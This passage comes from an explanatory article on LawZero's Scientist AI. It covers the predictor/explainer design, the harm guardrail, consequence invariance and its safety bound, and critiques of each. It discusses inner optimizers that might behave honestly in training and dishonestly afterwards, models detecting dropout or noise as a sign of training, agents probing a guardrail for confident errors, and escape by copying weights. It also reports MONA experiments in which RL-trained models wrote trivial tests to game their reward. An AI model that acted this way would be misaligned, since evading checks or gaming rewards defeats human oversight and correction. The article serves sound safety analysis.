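For questions that are too hard to answer in one pass through a network, the design adds a second trained model, the explainer, which proposes a few hidden statements that might be relevant to the query. The predictor then estimates how probable those statements are and what would follow if they were true.

For the bank, the explainer might propose $Z$: all ten posts repeat a single source. Suppose the predictor gives $Z$ a probability of 0.9 after taking the wording and timing of the posts into account. The probability of insolvency is 0.18 if $Z$ is true and 0.99 if it is false, so the overall answer is

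$$0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.1 \times 0.99 \approx 0.26$$

The system can compute this sum exactly when there is only one extra statement, but when there are dozens it estimates the sum by sampling. It picks a truth value for each statement according to the predictor's probabilities, then computes the probability of $X$ given those values. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare the network's immediate answer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1", which is fast and intuitive, and the explainer's slower route to "System 2".

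The explainer also works during training, picking out the hidden statements most relevant to each record. The predictor learns by assigning probabilities to these statements. Without the explainer, the model would have to consider every statement that might explain a record, such as a post about a bank.

A user can see the proposed statements along with the answer. These statements resemble the written reasoning of current language models, but each has its own probability, and training penalises steps that do not support the conclusion. A user who sees "all ten posts repeat a single source: 0.9" knows what to investigate. The explainer only proposes statements, and the predictor judges how likely each one is to be true. A bad explainer could still make the slow answer worse than the fast one by failing to propose an important statement.

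### Releasing an answer or withholding it

The predictor always returns a number. The scaffold's rules determine whether anyone sees it, and those rules must be explicit and open to audit.

One complication is that publishing a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Suppose the user asks whether the bank will fail within a month. If nobody publishes anything, the probability is 0.1. But a published forecast would frighten depositors, and a forecast of $q$ would raise the true probability to $0.1 + 0.5q$. Publishing 0.1 would then be a mistake, because it would push the probability up to 0.15. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.2. Bengio and colleagues write the general condition as

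$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the released answer, and "do" means that the predictor should work out the effects of releasing $q$. This can alter its estimates of the future but not of the past. A forecast can start a run on the bank next week, but it can't change whether the bank was insolvent yesterday.

Sometimes several forecasts satisfy the condition. If a forecast of 5 percent would keep depositors calm and one of 90 percent would cause a panic, both might turn out to be accurate. The predictor has no basis for choosing between them, so the scaffold follows a written rule, such as taking the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the scaffold releases one that comes close to satisfying it.

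The guardrail then decides whether to release the answer at all. The designers first describe a harmful event, $H$, in ordinary language. Here it could be a panic that brings down several banks. The predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the system releases its answer and again if it abstains, and the guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

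If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, $\alpha$, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the number. Suppose the panic has a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.01 if it answers. The log-odds are then $-6.9$ and $-4.6$, so $\Delta$ is about 2.3. A threshold of 1 would block the answer, and a threshold of 3 would allow it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the designers.

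In one LawZero example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the 55 percent estimate. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7.

Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare disasters than likely ones. With a threshold of 2.25, it would block an answer that raised the risk of a banking panic from 0.1 to 1 percent ($\Delta \approx 2.3$) but release one that raised it from 50 to 90 percent ($\Delta \approx 2.2$). Most people would want the opposite. Designers who expect to use the system during a crisis would need a second rule that limits the increase in the probability itself.

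Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.3 to the log-odds of the disaster would all pass a threshold of 1, but if their effects add up, they multiply the odds by about 20. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk from a whole deployment. They leave open how to enforce it through decisions about single answers, but suggest a fixed allowance for each answer or a running budget.

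The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the safe option. It usually is for a question-answering system, but an AI halfway through adjusting a patient's medication can't simply stop. When the guardrail checks an agent's actions, somebody has to design a cautious fallback for when it blocks one.

### What LawZero has built and what it plans

The July 2026 paper is theoretical. It gives a bound, under several assumptions, on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It states what contextualization and the training loss would have to achieve, but leaves their construction to later work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The closest thing to a working part that Bengio and colleagues cite is a 2022 method by Deleu and colleagues, which trains a network to sample causal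 diagrams roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. This is a far smaller problem than estimating the truth of any English sentence.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, after incubating it at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports initial donations of US$30 million and a later major grant from the Gates Foundation. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the launch funding as $40 million, about the same amount if that is in Canadian dollars.

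In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that listed LawZero's kind of research as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, they announced joint funding for the organisation. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, gives the sum as 300 million Canadian dollars, while LawZero (2026) describes it as a commitment of "up to" that amount. Even a large part of that would be several times LawZero's launch funding.

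LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin, and computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Riehl reports that LawZero needs the computing power to pursue its research at scale, which fits the decision to train a predictor from scratch.

In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. LawZero also expects scientists to use the predictor to generate and assess hypotheses in fields from medicine to climate change. It is also researching how to build agents on top of the predictor.

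A guardrail that catches harmful actions would be useful, but it would not by itself show that the design's distinctive idea works, because developers can already use an ordinary language model to judge whether an action looks dangerous. To show that, LawZero would have to train two models of the same size on the same sources, one with contextualized records and hidden truth variables and one on plain text, and find that the first gives more honest estimates of harm.

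## Whether honest prediction would make the system safe

Even if LawZero runs that comparison and finds that the contextualized model gives more honest estimates of harm, the model will still make mistakes, because no network can match the ideal Bayesian answer on every question. Safety then depends on which mistakes it makes. Being too lax on a few scattered questions does limited damage, but a guardrail that is too lax at every point a harmful plan has to pass is dangerous, whatever caused the errors.

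Bengio and colleagues argue that training would almost never produce a predictor with that pattern of errors. They start from three premises. Serious harm requires many underestimates of risk that fit together. Predictors that make such a set of errors are rare, even among predictors with the same training loss. And training does not favour these predictors, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

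### Harm that takes many errors

The designers choose a harmful event, $H$, and a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on how much the whole deployment may raise its log-odds. A predictor $Q$ counts as dangerous if it exceeds the limit even with its guardrail in place:

$$\operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{deploy } Q) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{always abstain}) > A_{\text{safe}}$$

A limit of 1 allows deployment to multiply the odds of the event by up to about 2.7. The probabilities in this definition come from $P_n$, the ideal Bayesian answer given the data, so "dangerous" means dangerous as far as the data can show.

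One of the paper's examples is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where $H$ is severe psychological harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to harm each user gradually. If this takes 100 critical messages for each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to pass 10,000 messages that it should have blocked for $H$ to occur.

The argument covers only harms that need many errors like these, or a few extremely large ones. Bengio and colleagues hope to cover harms that include escape from human oversight, but an AI agent trying to copy its weights to an outside server might need only one wrong approval if there were no other safeguards. Lu and Bengio want independent verification and operational controls around the predictor, which would raise the number of errors an escape requires.

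### What training may not reward

Consequence invariance should keep training from favouring dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues define it both mathematically and as a rule for engineers. Under the rule, the training loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to keep may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This covers consequences that have already happened and those that somebody merely predicts or wants.

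This forbids much current practice, including RLHF, which rewards answers for their effect on raters. Developers also could not let the predictor learn from its own forecasting errors after release, or feed the results of deployment back into the same training run. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) also ruled out anticipated feedback, in which a model uses its own picture of the world to work out which biased forecasts would reduce its future errors. The predictor may still forecast consequences, a distinction LawZero describes as predicting versus steering.

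Taken strictly, the rule applies beyond a single training run. Bengio and colleagues exclude any loop in which deployment results determine which future predictors developers select. A company would find this hard to follow. If it sells two predictors and discontinues the one whose forecasts disappoint customers, it has selected a predictor based on the consequences of deployment, even if both training runs followed the rule.

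The mathematical definition uses rearrangements of the future. Let $\sigma$ be a reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet is an example. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that gives each question the answer $Q$ would give to the rearranged question. A training loss $J$ and a training process $\nu$ are consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

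$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q), \qquad \nu(Q \to Q') = \nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

where $\nu(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training step turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. Training then treats heads and tails alike. A loss that favoured predictors whose release made heads more common would change when heads and tails swapped places, so it would break the definition.

A toy example in the paper shows why accuracy alone is not enough to make a predictor safe. A number goes up or down by one at each step. The forecast affects the outcome, so if the predictor publishes any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for a step up, that becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct. A predictor that publishes 0.75 whenever the number is below 10, and 0.25 otherwise, will drive the number to about 10 and hold it there.

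Rewarding the predictor for accuracy after its forecast is released would encourage such behaviour. A forecast of 0.5 gives the predictor an average loss of 0.69 nats per step, whereas a forecast of 0.75 gives only 0.56, because publishing it makes the number's movements more predictable. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast and careers advice, Bengio said, as an extreme case, that the world would be much easier to predict if people killed each other.

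A consequence-invariant predictor could not hold the number at 10. Since up and down are mirror images in this example, it has to satisfy

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the current number. If it publishes 0.75 at 5, it has to publish 0.25 at −5, which pushes the number further from 10. (Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process only, since a half-trained predictor will break it through ordinary uneven errors.)

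The protection has gaps. A predictor could still drive the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. In general, the symmetry rules out steering towards an outcome only if that outcome has an equally probable counterpart that a query can describe. The counterpart of heads is tails, but it is hard to say what the counterpart of "people lose control of AI" would be. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how often this condition holds, and they leave the exact relation between the rule and the mathematical definition to future work. For now, the argument relies more on the rule, which engineers can at least check by reading the training code.

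### The bound

Two predictors with the same loss can differ in what they get wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss and ask what fraction of each band is dangerous. Their main theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{training has produced a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

and it holds at every step of training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times more common training can make them within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability of getting one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times as common, the bound would be 1 and guarantee nothing.

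The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ by definition, so the average over bands is too. The proof doesn't use consequence invariance, which is a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. LawZero presented the paper as a formal safety case, and it does have that form, but its case for safety depends entirely on the claim that both factors are small, and nobody can compute either one directly.

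The argument depends on comparing predictors with the same loss. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck. That improbability is not enough on its own, because a random network cannot translate French either, yet training produces networks that can, since translating well lowers the loss. The claim has to be that, among equally accurate predictors, nothing that training responds to distinguishes the dangerous ones from the harmless ones.

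It is also hard to measure how rare dangerous networks are among those with low loss, where rarity matters most. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers cannot estimate the dangerous fraction by generating random networks and counting.

Bengio and colleagues use a geometric argument to support the claim of rarity. They treat a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. Suppose there are a million questions and 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm. If the direction is random, those 10,000 account for 1 percent of the total squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the probability that they account for 2 percent or more is below $10^{-850}$, because with so many dimensions their share is almost always close to the average.

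But a network's errors do not point in a random direction. The paper acknowledges that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along "flat" directions, in which a predictor can change a lot without changing its loss.

### Independent errors and shared causes

In an example with invented numbers, a harmful plan requires the guardrail to make thirty particular errors, each of which has a 1 percent probability on its own.

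| Relation between the thirty errors | Probability of all thirty |
|---|---|
| Independent | $10^{-60}$ |
| Independent, except that one predictor in a million has a single fault that causes all thirty | about $10^{-6}$ |
| Perfectly correlated | $10^{-2}$ |

Even a very unlikely shared cause makes the calculation for independent errors irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues give a similar figure for the chatbot example, $10^{-20000}$ for 10,000 independent errors of 1 percent each, but note that their theorem does not assume independence. Bengio used the board game Go to make the same point. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with a probability of $10^{-200}$. Yet Go programs routinely win, because training for victory correlates their moves. Consequence invariance removes that sort of correlation, but not correlations that arise without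 any reward for harm.

A predictor's errors on different questions are probably correlated to some degree, because the same weights produce every answer. If a network has wrongly learned that a sedative is harmless, it will underestimate the risk in every question that involves the sedative. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous whatever causes its errors, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to be small for simple misunderstandings as well as for elaborate deception.

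They reply that a systematic misunderstanding would tend to conflict with paraphrases, implications and other evidence, and that training penalises such conflicts. This works well for a common sedative with thousands of toxicology records, but less well for an obscure one, where the misunderstanding contradicts few records and adds almost nothing to the loss. The rarity argument is therefore convincing against an intricate plot that arises by chance, but much less convincing against a single fault that affects many answers.

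### Goal-seeking inside the network

To predict people well, a network has to model how they pursue their goals. A network that can find good chess moves, for example, can more easily predict a player's next move. Training that rewards only accuracy could therefore produce an inner optimizer, a goal-seeking process inside the predictor.

In a discussion on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, one participant argues that any highly capable system must be goal-directed to some degree, however developers trained it. Another suggests that high capability implies only that a system can pursue goals, which it may take from the context, and not that it has one fixed goal in every context. The first participant partly agrees but considers a system without a fixed goal unstable.

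A good predictor needs this ability in order to forecast what a schemer would do. The ability becomes dangerous if the same process starts to choose the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process could cause serious harm only by showing up in the system's explanations or by producing coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions, and that these errors raise the loss. They do not try to prove that no such process will arise.

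The rise in loss could be tiny, however. The design requires training to give safety questions some minimum weight in the loss. Suppose they receive 5 percent and the inner optimizer distorts one in 10,000 of them. The distorted answers make up five millionths of the total weight, too little to distinguish this predictor from many harmless ones. The defence again depends on such predictors being rare, but the errors would be correlated because they share a single cause, the inner optimizer. Even so, removing the reward for outcomes removes the most obvious reason for training to favour an inner optimizer, and reinforcement learning on results has no equivalent protection.

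### Telling training from use

An inner optimizer could avoid the penalty by answering honestly during training and dishonestly afterwards. The paper's theory rules this out because the loss covers every question the predictor could receive. But real training can cover only a sample of those questions, and a network might detect signs that it is in training.

LawZero researchers have found one possible sign. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal numbers of language models while the models processed a sentence, then asked the models about it. They either added random noise or applied dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and scales up the rest. Developers sometimes use dropout during training and then switch it off. The first version of the experiment, summarised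 on LawZero's *Research* page, used models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the revised version uses eight models with up to 36 billion.

In the easiest test, the model received two sentences and had to pick the disturbed one. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80 percent of the time, and most were always right. To check whether the disturbance simply drew the model to that sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked simple questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals, and disturbed one sentence at random. At the strengths used in the later tests, accuracy on these questions stayed at 95 percent or above.

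In the next test, each model read a single sentence and answered whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. Most answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger, though three of the eight did poorly.

Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Without labelled examples, only two models, both from the Qwen family, got better at recognising both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, correctly identified noise up to 86.7 percent of the time when the options were "masking" and "jitter". Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", produced no similar pattern. Most of the other models learned to tell dropout from noise after seeing labelled examples. This is surprising because, according to their technical documentation, none of the models had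 encountered either disturbance in training.

The experiment shows that models can detect a disturbance when asked about it. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether any model behaves differently because of one, and a predictor without goals would have no reason to. But if an inner optimizer did arise, it could use dropout to decide when to behave well, even without a clue in the prompt.

Developers can avoid this signal by training without dropout, as many now do. Noise may be harder to leave out. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees depend partly on adding it during training. That noise would go into the weight updates rather than directly into the internal numbers, so LawZero would have to test separately whether a network can detect it.

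### Forecasts about a world that contains the forecaster

If voters trusted an AI so completely that they elected whichever candidate it named, a forecast for either candidate would be accurate. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours this example to explain how a predictor could gain influence without ever being wrong. The scaffold's written rule for choosing among consistent forecasts is supposed to handle such cases.

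This moves the choice from weights that nobody can read to a rule that people can inspect and dispute, but it does not make the choice neutral. If the rule selects the forecast with the lower risk of harm, the system's estimates of harm determine the election's outcome. Withholding the forecast is the only neutral policy for a question like this.

To answer such questions, the predictor has to model itself as part of the world, so the paper adds a variable for every answer the system might release. An AI that models itself might also work out how biased answers would benefit it later. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would gain nothing, because its answers cannot change the fixed dataset used in the current training run.

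The reply is sound for a single run, but developers may add the results of deployment to the dataset for the next one. Suppose a predictor wrongly forecasts that a poor region will stay poor. The forecast keeps investors away, the region stays poor, and the next predictor is trained on records that seem to confirm the forecast. The error can persist across versions even though no part of the system has the goal of preserving it.

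### Knowledge the model does not put into words

A network trained on accountants' reports may detect that a bank is hiding losses but still give the answer an accountant would, because that is what it learned to predict. Developers cannot correct this with labelled examples, since nobody has the true answers to use as labels. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

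Scientist AI's hidden variables are statements in ordinary language, so a person can ask directly about one, such as "the bank is hiding losses." In the usual version of the problem, the hidden variables have no names, so researchers do not know where to look for the model's beliefs.

Bengio does not claim that this solves ELK. He treats the predictor as a classifier that labels a statement true, false or unknown. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be right, but it may answer "unknown" when it could have deduced the answer. For a guardrail, that is the better error, because "unknown" blocks the action.

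Future harm is usually uncertain, so the question of whether a plan will cause harm may never get a confident answer. Bengio proposes asking instead whether the probability of harm, given the data, lies between two numbers, such as 1 and 2 percent. That question has a definite answer, though finding it may take enormous computing power.

The promise is weaker for a real predictor with limited training. Bengio and colleagues show only that unjustified confidence becomes rare among the questions the system receives, provided training converges as they assume. Some rare questions will still get confident wrong answers. Ordinary users might seldom ask them, but an AI agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for them. Bengio agreed in the interview that a fully adversarial agent will always find a way around an imperfect guardrail. He wants to prevent this by training the agent and the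 guardrail together, but the paper's proof does not cover that approach.

Some of a network's knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. For that knowledge, Bengio and colleagues fall back on the claim that coordinated errors are rare. When an audience member asked after the talk which part of the research would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the hidden variables drift away from the meaning of the words that label them, and said he could not completely rule it out. A drifting variable would also be a shared cause of many errors, so this risk affects the bound too.

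### When the ideal answer is wrong

The theorem defines danger using $P_n$, which can be mistaken. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, the ideal predictor will rate it as safe and the guardrail will approve it. By that definition, this predictor is not dangerous even if the chemical kills people. Bengio and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

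They also have to assume that a system using the ideal predictor would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If this assumption fails, training leads towards a dangerous target, and predictors close to that target are likely to be dangerous too. If it holds and training reaches the target, the system is safe without any claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. The bound is needed because every predictor built in practice will fall short of the ideal.

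A misleading theory might also fit the data. Ordinary science might explain the records, but so might a theory in which a hidden schemer produced them all. Bengio and colleagues reply that people would notice such a theory in the system's explanations, and that it would make the guardrail more cautious because a theory about a schemer predicts harm.

Past data cannot distinguish ordinary science from a theory that agrees with it everywhere except that it understates one future danger, so only the prior can make that theory less probable. Under a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of length, a theory that needs 100 extra bits starts out about $10^{30}$ times less probable. That would be ample protection, but Bengio and colleagues only argue that harmful mechanisms should occupy a small part of the space of theories. They do not calculate how many extra bits those mechanisms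 would need.

### What the argument excludes and how to test it

The paper excludes several other risks: people who use an honest predictor to do harm, attackers who craft deceptive queries, and anyone who rigs the prior or the dataset to steer the answers. It also excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power and are not coordinated with each other. The guarantee applies to a single predictor and does not cover several predictors that interact or agents that developers build on top of one.

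The bound would also no longer apply if LawZero started from an existing language model, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare at the start of training, which is plausible for a model with random weights but less so for one that has already learned to imitate people.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors from different random weights, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would show little, because no feasible sample could distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

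For $C_{\text{bad}}$, one proposed test is to choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous set and check whether information available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, predicts which of several equally accurate predictors belong to the stand-in set. If it does, training could be making that set's members more common.

Correlation would be easier to measure. Researchers could give several hundred small predictors the same thirty related safety questions and count how often each one seriously underestimates the risk. If the errors were independent and each question had a 1 percent chance of producing one, only about one predictor in 300 would make three or more. Finding predictors that made ten or twenty would be strong evidence that the errors had shared causes, and those predictors' explanations might reveal the causes.

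LawZero plans to start with honesty. Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours: training models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, and fine-tuning existing models on contextualized data to see whether deception declines without a loss of capability. He expects the first versions to be "scrappy" and probably not to meet all the theorem's conditions.

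## What capability is lost when agency is reduced

Under LawZero's safety argument, a predictor must not be trained on the consequences of its answers. This rules out one of the main ways AI systems improve, which is by acting and learning from the result. A system that only predicts could fall behind on tasks that require action, and it might even end up worse at prediction.

### Why agents might outperform tools

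The first of Gwern's two arguments is economic. When people have to approve every step, they become the bottleneck. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, making the program infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. Human checks can also lose their value as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

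The size of this bottleneck varies a lot between tasks. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where software can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes three weeks, an hour of human review adds about 0.2 percent to the delay.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and engineers want to find it to within a degree. Testing at random takes on the order of a thousand tests, while always testing the midpoint of the remaining range takes ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ falls from roughly $1/\epsilon$ to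 $\log(1/\epsilon)$ when the learner picks them.

The essay's best-known example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it explored positions that never occur in the human records.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how large the gap is or how much extra training the agent needs.

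Much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the computation, such as attention, which every transformer uses, and choosing which training examples to process next. A system can do these things without preferring any state of the world. Bengio and colleagues even allow a trained component to choose database searches and other tool calls, provided that success means a more accurate estimate and not an effect on the world. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely in a simulator with known rules. Gwern's argument is therefore most worrying for a pure predictor when it needs data that do not exist yet and that only action in the real world can produce.

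### Learning causes without acting

Some critics of Scientist AI go further and argue that a system can't learn what causes what unless it intervenes. Suppose hospital records show that 80 percent of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't. The drug may work, or doctors may have given it to patients who were less ill. If the records omit how ill each patient was, both explanations fit the data, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right. A trial that assigns the drug by coin toss could, because illness would then have no influence on who takes it.

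A system can learn from an experiment that someone else runs. Medical trials, laboratory notebooks and software repositories already record what people did and what happened next. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train its model on such "trajectories", and that they could come from any agent. The model can also narrow the possible explanations by assuming, for example, that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right about familiar causes.

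This is a good reply for questions that people have already investigated, but it is weaker for questions about a drug nobody has taken, or for a guardrail judging an action nobody has tried. Bengio expects a model that has learned causal mechanisms to cope better with new situations, since the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. That is plausible, but it depends on the model learning those mechanisms in training.

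A predictor can also help people choose the next experiment. The standard measure is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about which theory is right:

$$\text{gain} = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(T \mid r)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the theory, $r$ is the result of the experiment, and $H$ is uncertainty in nats. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give a positive result with probability 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, so its expected gain is 0.37 nats. Another would give a positive result with probability 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second, so its expected gain is only 0.005 nats. The predictor supplies all these probabilities without having the goal of running any experiment.

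A program that picks the most informative experiment and runs it is an agent, with information as its goal. Some informative experiments would injure people, so Bengio would have the guardrail check each experiment before it runs.

The predictor still learns more slowly than an agent. It can receive a new result as input immediately, but its weights change only in a later training run, and consequence invariance prevents it from practising a skill by trial and error.

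### What reinforcement learning has added

Researchers can measure the value of such practice by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an unusually direct comparison using R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

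Part of that gain may be greater reliability rather than new ability. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but with enough attempts the purely pretrained models solved more of the problems. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found an exception in which a small model, after unusually long reinforcement learning, solved some problems that its original version never solved in any number of attempts.

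If the gain is mostly in reliability, a scaffold could recover some of it by sampling repeatedly. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of attempts has about a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. But this takes up to 60 times the compute, and it only works if there is a way to identify the right answer.

Reliability also matters more in long tasks than in competition problems. An agent that has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, and can't recover from mistakes, finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time. A predictor that looks almost as good as an ordinary model on single questions could therefore do much worse as the core of an agent.

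*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Google Cloud that took on 107 problems from recent publications and improved on the best human result in 86 of them, with an average relative gain of 25.2 percent. The main results don't include a comparison with a non-agentic system, so they don't show how much of this success came from agency and how much from the underlying model's knowledge.

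### Tasks that need only predictions, and Drexler's services

For some tasks, reducing agency should sacrifice very little capability. A forecaster, a toxicologist or a scientist ranking hypotheses needs a good estimate, and then a person decides what to do. The same goes for LawZero's planned guardrail. But customers also pay for a lot that these uses leave out. As Gwern points out, people want to reach their destination, not just get good advice about the route.

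In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed that many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited resources, could together provide broad capability and cover the remaining tasks without one general-purpose agent. Services can also develop new services, so the collection can expand into new fields without any part having an open-ended goal. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, and a third estimate toxicity, each stopping when it delivers its result.

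Some of these services could be agents within their narrow tasks. Drexler does not dismiss the danger from broader agents. According to a quotation in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he treats the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

Gwern expects agents to win in the market and lists Drexler's work as an argument for the opposite outcome. The result depends largely on what information is lost when work is divided among services. A toxicity service that receives only a molecule can't detect that last month's laboratory samples were contaminated, while a single agent that had followed the project might. Giving each service the whole project history would fix this, but it would also make the services less bounded. A program that combines the services to reach a goal is itself an agent, although people can read its plan. Drexler argues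 from economics and engineering judgement, and doesn't measure how much capability would be lost by dividing the work.

### MONA: learning one step at a time

Researchers have measured how much capability is lost under a more modest restriction. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind kept reinforcement learning but stopped it from rewarding an action for what happens later. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

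Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ to increase all the rewards from then on, while MONA uses only the reward at that step:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The term $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

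In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct, and the model's code passes 70 percent of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a total reward of $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ for thorough tests and $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ for trivial ones, which encourages the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, so both kinds of test earn the same reward of 0.1.

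The models behaved accordingly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they wrote tests that were easy to pass, such as sets that all had the same correct output, and their code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA they earned less reward in training but wrote better code. (Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer", so that training had something to improve.)

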